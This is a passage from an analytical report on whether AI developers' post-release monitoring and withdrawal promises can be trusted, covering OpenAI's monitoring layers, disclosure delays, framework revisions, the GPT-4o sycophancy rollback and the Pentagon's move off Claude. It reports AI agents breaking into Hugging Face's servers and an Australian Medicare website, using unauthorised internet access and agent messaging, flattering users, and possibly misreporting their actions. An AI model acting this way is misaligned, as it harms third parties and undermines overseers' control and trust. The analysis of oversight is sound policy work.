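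Some harms leave no sign in any single conversation. Suppose employers use a model to screen job applications, and it recommends 50 per cent of applicants from one group but only 48 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. Each recommendation looks reasonable by itself, and someone would have to compare about 10,000 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few employers have that many, the developer may not know which group an applicant belongs to, and rejected applicants may not know that an AI was involved.

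Finding such a harm requires data from many companies. Stein and Dunlop mention a precedent in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers. But they warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, and mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. There can be good reasons not to monitor some uses, but the developer should still count those uses as unmonitored when it decides whether monitoring can replace a test.

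### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives unusually specific figures for monitoring inside the company. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response.

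OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes an hour after detection. The targets don't limit how long harm can continue before the system detects it, so they cover only part of the detection lag.

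OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, although this varies widely with the type of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said the cost came from internal research and wouldn't be passed on to customers. The company didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring public use may cost more or less, but an overhead near 20 per cent would give a developer a strong reason to monitor as little as possible.

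The new system covers training by trial and error and evaluations in which models at or above a set level of capability can use tools. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it did not monitor the evaluations in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a serious weakness in monitoring only what looks dangerous, because a developer that underestimates a model also fails to monitor it.

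OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long the company took to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access and unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were. The models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, about nine days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

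OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been ample time to pause the evaluations. But OpenAI also used its findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well they would handle new kinds.

The incident is an imperfect guide to public releases because these internal models lacked protections that customers' versions have. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's normal setup could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. But the evaluations were also easier to monitor than customers' use, because OpenAI ran them itself and didn't face privacy limits or missing records. Monitoring may also become more difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced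 AI, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The delay in telling others

The people affected by a harm may not know about it even after the developer does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

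| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
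| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister makes the breach public | 97 |

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026), an early Associated Press report, dates the break-in to 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also places it in June.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, which it could not have done without stored records. The review explains much of the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. OpenAI then emailed a government agency's address for public reports of security problems, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. ABC News reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way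 too long" and criticised how it had notified the government. Australian agencies had also failed to detect the breach.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and ministers described the data as not particularly sensitive. But the website's weakness was still there when the agency checked in September, so for almost three months someone else could have found and used it. OpenAI could pause its own agent, but only the agency could repair the website, and it couldn't start until it knew about the weakness.

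OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster than the wiki posts, one day after it linked its models to the break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the break-in as a security incident, whereas the wiki posts seemed more like a research finding. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. How a company classifies an incident can therefore affect how soon others learn of it.

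OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, sets out in advance which kinds of misalignment, or unintended behaviour by a model, OpenAI will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will include. The framework is voluntary and covers cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. OpenAI published it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

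Agreed categories should make it harder to leave out an awkward case. A public report months later, though, is of little use to people who have to repair something. They need a direct, early warning, even if the developer's investigation is incomplete. Some laws set reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident, but such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

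### What a checkable promise would specify

A promise to "monitor for harm" is almost impossible to break, because a developer can keep it by watching very little. One that outsiders could check would specify five things:

1. Coverage: the share of use that the developer monitors, with a list of what it leaves out, such as customers whose data it doesn't keep or copies on other companies' clouds.
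2. Catch rate: the share of failures that the monitoring finds, for each type of harm, together with the number of false alarms. The developer can estimate this by planting known failures among ordinary conversations. OpenAI already tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.
3. Detection lag: the longest cases as well as the average, since an average can hide a delay like the one in the Medicare case.
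4. Staffing: how many alerts people can examine each day, and who can pause a model at night or at the weekend without asking for further approval.
5. Disclosure deadline: how soon the developer will warn those affected, counted from the first well-founded suspicion, and which named contact must confirm receipt.

The developer should give these figures for the particular harm that the skipped tests would have covered. A 95 per cent catch rate for abusive language does not justify skipping a test for dangerous medical advice. Outside assessors would have to check the figures, because a developer that chooses which failures to plant when testing its monitoring can choose ones that are easy to catch.

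Monitoring can also get worse after release, for example when more customers move to clouds that the developer can't monitor. The promise should therefore require the developer to restrict the model if coverage or the catch rate falls below the stated level, even if nobody has found any harm yet. The restriction should last until the developer restores the monitoring.

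## Deciding to withdraw: sunk costs, revenue and competitors

A developer that has found a serious harm still has to decide what to do about it. By then the model has paying customers, so the developer would lose far more money by withdrawing it than it did by promising to.

### Why the promise becomes harder to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could keep people away by refusing to build flood defences. But people know that once there are enough houses, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for dams. The government may have meant to refuse, but its best choice changed once the houses were there.

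A promise to withdraw an AI model can fail in the same way. After release, other businesses build on the model, and they build more freely if they doubt that the developer would ever withdraw it. In the worked example on early release, leaving the defective model in use causes another 5,100 units of harm. If a withdrawal would cost users more than that, even a developer that cared only about the public would break its promise. A developer that also cares about profit may break it even when users would lose much less.

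Kydland and Prescott wanted to bind policymakers with rules that are slow to change. They suggested, for example, that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. AI developers can usually change their safety frameworks much faster.

### When withdrawal pays for the developer

A developer that considers only its own interests withdraws a model if

lost profit + compensation to customers < expected fines + expected liability + expected loss of reputation

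The left side is the cost of withdrawing, and the right side is the cost of staying on the market. Only costs that depend on the decision count, so fines for harm already done are left out if the developer will owe them either way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a defective model earns $20 million a week and that a replacement will be ready in 25 weeks. If the developer withdraws the model now, it loses $12 million a week, because some customers will move to its older models. That comes to $300 million over the 25 weeks, and $50 million in compensation brings the cost of withdrawal to $350 million.

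If the developer leaves the model available, there is a 30 per cent chance that the public will find out it knew about the defect. The developer would then face $200 million in fines, $400 million in liability and $300 million in reputational damage. The expected cost of keeping the model available is 0.3 × $900 million = $270 million, so the developer saves $80 million by breaking its promise. If the defect does $1 billion of harm to the public over those 25 weeks, withdrawing the model is clearly right for society, but the developer won't do it.

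The same developer could have made its promise sincerely. Suppose the promise let it release the model 12 weeks early, which is worth $240 million if the model is sound. If the chance of a defect was 5 per cent, the expected extra cost of keeping the promise was only 0.05 × $80 million = $4 million, and the developer would gladly have signed a binding contract. Once it finds the defect, it has already released the model early, and keeping the promise costs the full $80 million. A developer that expects to keep its promise gives up little by making it binding, so unwillingness to do so is a reason to doubt the promise.

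This developer would withdraw the model if the chance of exposure were above 350 / 900, or about 39 per cent. Outside researchers and whistleblowers can therefore change its decision by raising that chance, even if the penalties stay the same. If growth doubles both lost profit and compensation before the developer finds the defect, the required chance rises to 78 per cent. That probably overstates the effect, because liability would also grow with the number of people harmed, but it suggests that a long delay in detecting the defect makes withdrawal less likely as well as later.

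Competition can also make withdrawal more expensive. If every customer left for a rival instead of using the developer's older models, lost profit would be $500 million and the required chance of exposure would be 61 per cent. Some of those customers might never return, which would raise the required chance further.

### Three costs that people confuse

The $350 million excludes the cost of training the model. That money has already been spent whether or not the developer withdraws the model, so it should not affect the decision. People often confuse this sunk cost with two other costs that do matter.

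| Cost | Should the developer count it? | Should society count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on the model (sunk cost) | No | No |
| Profit the model would still earn | Yes | Only in part, because some of it would go to rivals instead |
| What users lose by changing models (switching costs) | Only if it leads to compensation or lost sales | Yes, in full |

An executive who says the company has spent too much to stop may really mean that the model is about to make a lot of money. Continuing because of past spending is a mistake, while continuing for future profit is a rational business decision, so they call for different remedies. Penalties can outweigh future profit, but if the problem is attachment to past spending, giving the decision to somebody else may help more.

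### Experiments on escalating commitment

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether people put more money into a failing decision when it was their own. 240 business students played the finance chief of a fictional company that had given $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. Some students had chosen the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told some students that the division had since done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

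Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it $13.07 million on average. When a predecessor had chosen the division, students gave it $9.43 million. When the division did well, the averages were $9.18 million from students who had chosen it themselves and $8.35 million from those whose predecessor had chosen it. The company had already spent the same $10 million in every case, so the experiment shows the effect of personal responsibility more than of sunk costs.

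In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. They asked people to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 (85 per cent) would have spent the last $1 million of the $10 million budget. When the airline had not yet started such a project, only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) would have spent $1 million on it.

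They also ran a field experiment with 60 people who bought theatre season tickets. Some paid the full $15, and others received a surprise discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half.

The airline question has a flaw, because the company in the first version had both spent money on its project and nearly finished it. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated these two factors in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993) and found that closeness to completion mattered much more than the money spent.

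Later studies generally support a sunk-cost effect, but often a smaller one. Klein and colleagues' *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman and colleagues had people play a treasure-hunting game for money and found only small and inconsistent effects. A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility made people persist more.

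Much of this evidence comes from students making hypothetical decisions, and withdrawing a harmful product is quite different from skipping a football game. A more relevant study of real companies, Staw, Barsade and Koput's *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. It found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans when senior managers had left. New managers may simply have wanted to blame their predecessors for the losses. Even so, it seems unwise to leave the decision to withdraw a model entirely to the person who approved its release.

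### What triggers require and who decides

Of the 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. These conditions mostly concern a model that becomes dangerous before its developer has the right protections in place. They are much less useful once the model is on the market.

Under its Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is not a trigger for withdrawal, because the outcome of the review is left open. The framework also covers only extreme harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could hurt many people without coming near that level.

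OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, comes closer. Before deploying a model, OpenAI must record why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers if OpenAI published them and committed to restricting the model if one of them occurred. For models covered by EU law, the framework instead provides for a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report.

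OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they pick, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the internal safety group that advises on these decisions, and can decide without its advice. The person who approved a release may therefore also decide whether to reverse it, much like the students in Staw's experiment who had made the first choice themselves. The main check is the board's power to overturn the decision.

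The structure below that level changed in 2026, although accounts differ on how much. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. Having a single head of safety could make it easier to raise an alarm, but under the published framework that person still doesn't have the final say.

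### When a rival releases first

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, then judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

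A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can already get what they need from another company, strict limits on OpenAI's model inconvenience its users and prevent little harm. But OpenAI judges whether the overall risk has increased, and a company losing customers to a rival has a reason to judge leniently.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from undercutting its rival, but it still lets the least careful company influence everyone else. Suppose we could score protections out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 90. If a rival released a similar model with protections that scored 60, OpenAI could drop to 61, and so could other companies with the same clause. Another company's release could therefore weaken a monitoring promise that depends on these protections. People would at least learn from the public announcement that this had happened.

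### How OpenAI rewrote its framework

OpenAI added the clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk. The two limits are hard to compare because OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now considers flawed. Under the new framework, it measures the model's abilities first and then assesses the safeguards separately.

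The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on usage rules and on monitoring how people use released models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the original framework's highest risk level, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

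OpenAI moved a risk out of its main pre-release framework and relied more on monitoring. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* takes a similar view of manipulation. The choice is questionable because people who don't notice manipulation won't complain about it, which makes it hard to detect after release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk of misaligned models used inside the company. But the post also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had generally not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

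In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite, this time because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and its upcoming model Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber risk. It wanted stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training and a broader approach than its existing framework. The change seems to be a tightening, though it began as a statement of intent. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices.

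### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its original Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that in February 2026 the company removed its commitment to halt development.

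Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor reported that an executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance.

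Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it could have made its pledge conditional on their behaviour from the start. A commitment to pause is most valuable when competition gives a developer strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic dropped its commitment in those conditions. Kydland and Prescott's government also has good reasons to build dams once people have built houses on the flood plain. If a developer keeps a promise only while it still agrees with it, the public is relying on the developer's current judgement rather than on the promise.

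The new policy added some compensating checks. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers make it harder to hide bad evidence, but they don't oblige the company to withdraw a model.

The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and July and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

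Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this quickly, and a two-year delay like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed would be far too long. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, which gives nobody time to object before it takes effect. A developer could instead tighten its rules immediately but give several months' notice before loosening them. It could also agree that each model stays subject to the withdrawal terms in force at its release, unless later terms are stricter.

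### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed their own work for safety in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause in training at Anthropic in September.

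OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a product and not just research time. The concerns included whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend on a voluntary process alone, and that people outside the company need a way to find out how it makes them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes.

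But holding back a new model is much cheaper than withdrawing one in use. The developer has no customers to compensate, no other company's product stops working, and the developer's existing models continue to earn money. In the invented example, if the new model would earn $12 million a week more than the older ones, a 12-week delay costs $144 million, compared with $350 million for the withdrawal. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI continued work on customer-facing products during its August pause.

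OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows how much freedom a trigger can leave a developer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. It introduced stricter controls and paused only the work that did not yet meet them. By the time it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it was describing the safeguards for release. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard that allowed the work to continue.

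Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing, an awkward time to draw attention to a risk. The company had dropped its commitment to halt nine months earlier. The article also reported criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and its chair, Max Tegmark, who objected to the race towards AI that can build itself.

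Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to hold models back in November, but after February nobody could have counted on that.

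None of these decisions withdrew a model that many customers were already paying for. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 affected a widely used model, but users got an earlier version in its place, so the company could keep their subscriptions.

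## Carrying out a rollback when other products run on the model

A developer that rolls back or withdraws a model has to avoid causing new harm. How hard that is depends mostly on how many other companies' products rely on the model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 was close to the easiest case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had updated the model's personality and helpfulness five times since May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

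OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in April. The new version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. The new version also fuelled users' anger, and its replies encouraged them to act on impulse.

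The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its figures and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

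The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The first users to get the faulty version had it for about five days.

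Monitoring worked well here, and the two-stage response was sensible. But OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong before the launch, so a few more days of testing might have made the rollback unnecessary. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is people's impressions.

Several things made this rollback easy. The previous version had been serving the same users a few days earlier, so OpenAI knew it could handle them. The update was to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app, so the company could reverse it without asking anyone else to change their software. The change was also small, and OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Few people could have come to rely on the new behaviour in five days. OpenAI met much more resistance when it later retired GPT-4o itself.

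### What a rollback needs

The developer first needs an earlier version that is safe. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer may have to withdraw older versions as well if it can't tell whether going back would solve the problem. A defect caused by data used to train both versions would remain after the rollback, so the developer should check the older version for the same defect before switching to it. It also has to keep that version compatible with the surrounding software, which changes over time.

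The older version can usually run on the same machines as the new one if the two are about the same size. If customers have to move to a different model, whoever runs that model needs spare capacity, and AI companies often have little. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026 because demand for Astra was straining its systems. Suppose two developers each serve half of a market, and each could handle 10 per cent more requests than it does now. If one withdraws its model, the other can take on only a tenth of the displaced requests.

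A rollback also depends on control of every copy, because cloud companies that run the model for their own customers have to make the change too. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners that hold a model's weights, but they also see an advantage in these arrangements, since a company that supplies the computers may be able to help shut down a model.

Somebody must have the authority to act at once. O'Brien and colleagues want the response plan to name the people who can order a restriction and to say who decides when senior managers can't be reached. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line call for the line to stop. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer service staff could pull a defective product from sale. An AI developer could similarly let the engineer on duty restrict a model at any hour, and require senior approval only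 to restore it. Mistaken restrictions would then be more common but short. For harms that develop faster than people can react, software can impose the restriction automatically.

Staff also need to practise stopping a model and replacing it, which are very different tasks. OpenAI can now halt a model across its research systems in under a minute, but in 2025 it took a day to move ChatGPT's users back to a version they had used the week before. When each hour of use is very dangerous, the developer should stop the model before arranging a replacement, even though some products will fail in the meantime.

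In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, citing national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). This is good evidence that it is technically possible for a developer to fully withdraw even its best commercial models, but poor evidence that a developer would choose to, since Anthropic was responding to a government order.

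### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback affects only what the model does next. If someone has already downloaded the weights, or the model has posted private data on a public site, the copies remain. In the worked example on early release, this harm counts toward K, the harm that keeping the promise doesn't reduce.

Agents can also cause lasting harm by deleting files, sending emails or placing orders before the developer stops them. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause damage too. If the developer withdraws the model while an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, the company is left with two incomplete databases and needs a log of the agent's actions to put them back together. Businesses that use agents should therefore have them work in stages that staff can reverse, and keep the log somewhere that doesn't depend on the model.

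A developer also can't take back advice that people have already followed. Some of GPT-4o's users relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI says it had not paid enough attention to. Monday's rollback would not have helped anyone who had quit a job that weekend because the flattering version encouraged it. A developer that has kept the conversations can find the people who received the worst answers and warn them, but it can't do so for customers whose data it doesn't store.

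Code that a model has written also stays in use after the model is withdrawn. If the model was withdrawn because it wrote insecure code, the withdrawal prevents new flaws, but customers still have to find the old ones. This may take much longer than the withdrawal, and they may have to do it without the model that helped them write the code.

### How other companies build on a model

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to sort claims. Its engineers write prompts that tell the model how to sort a claim and format its answer. They adjust the wording until this particular model answers reliably, often without knowing why one wording works better than another. They also write software to read the answers, and connect the model to tools such as the claims database. They test the system on past claims and decide when it should pass a case to a person. Auditors may have to certify the result,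 and staff gradually learn which mistakes to look for.

Changing the model can disrupt each of these steps. A new model may write dates differently, so the software misreads them. It may express more confidence, so fewer doubtful claims reach a person. The engineers have to adjust the prompts and rerun the tests, and the auditors may have certified only the old system.

A new model that scores as well as the old one can still be an unsafe substitute, because it may make different errors. Suppose both models handle 490 of 500 test claims correctly, but only two of their ten errors are on the same claims. The new model then gets eight claims wrong that the old one got right. At 10,000 claims a day, that would mean about 160 new errors, on claims where staff have learned not to expect them.

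Small differences matter even more when an agent carries out many steps in a row. If it gets each of ten steps right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task about 90 per cent of the time, but at 97 per cent a step, that falls to about 74 per cent.

Many products also depend on a model indirectly. The insurance company may buy its claims software from another firm, which accesses the model through a cloud provider. The insurer may not know which model it has been using, and it can't finish testing until the software firm has chosen a replacement.

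Returning to the previous version of the same model is usually easier, since long-standing customers still have prompts and tests that worked with it. This advantage shrinks over time as new customers join who have never used the older version and others build features that only the new one supports. A rollback that takes a day in the first week after the update may require months of work from customers a year later.

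### The US military's replacement of Claude

The US military had to go through these steps in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth allowed six months for the move to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

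Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cites people familiar with the dispute who disagreed about how long the military might be without a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks. Some said three months and others a year or more. To replace Claude, the military would have to reconfigure the data it fed into the models, review how it shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as expected. Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The head of one contractor expected that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters article in Air Force Times.

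The Pentagon didn't know exactly how much it used Claude, and was reportedly asking its commands to find out. One heavily affected system was Maven, the software company Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. It contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers faced losing agents they had made. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's head of AI said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model.

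Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times describes staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building on Claude, and a technology chief at one agency betting on a settlement before the deadline. A developer that withdraws a harmful model may face similar delays, because customers who think the model will soon return have little reason to spend money on replacing it. The courts didn't settle the matter quickly either. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) dates from 25 September, when most of the work was already over.

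The deadline moved twice. A memo of 6 March changed it from 27 August to 2 September, and a second, almost identical memo of 2 April, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), changed it to 29 September. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven, which had moved months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that cites the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

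The replacement therefore took a little over seven months, longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less than the most pessimistic forecasts. We know less about how well the new models worked. In March a contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to present the change as a success. Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision, and Sankar attributes Palantir's commercial growth to the ability to switch models.

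Most businesses don't need clearance for classified networks, so they should be able to change models faster than the military. But the military could keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives, which customers couldn't do in an urgent withdrawal. If the developer in the worked example gave its customers as long as the military had, the defective model would do about 3,100 units of harm. That exceeds the limit of 2,280, so early release would be wrong even if the developer were certain to keep its promise.

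The military's experience also doesn't apply to the whole government. In October the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, was offering them a 40 per cent discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### When a contract promises availability

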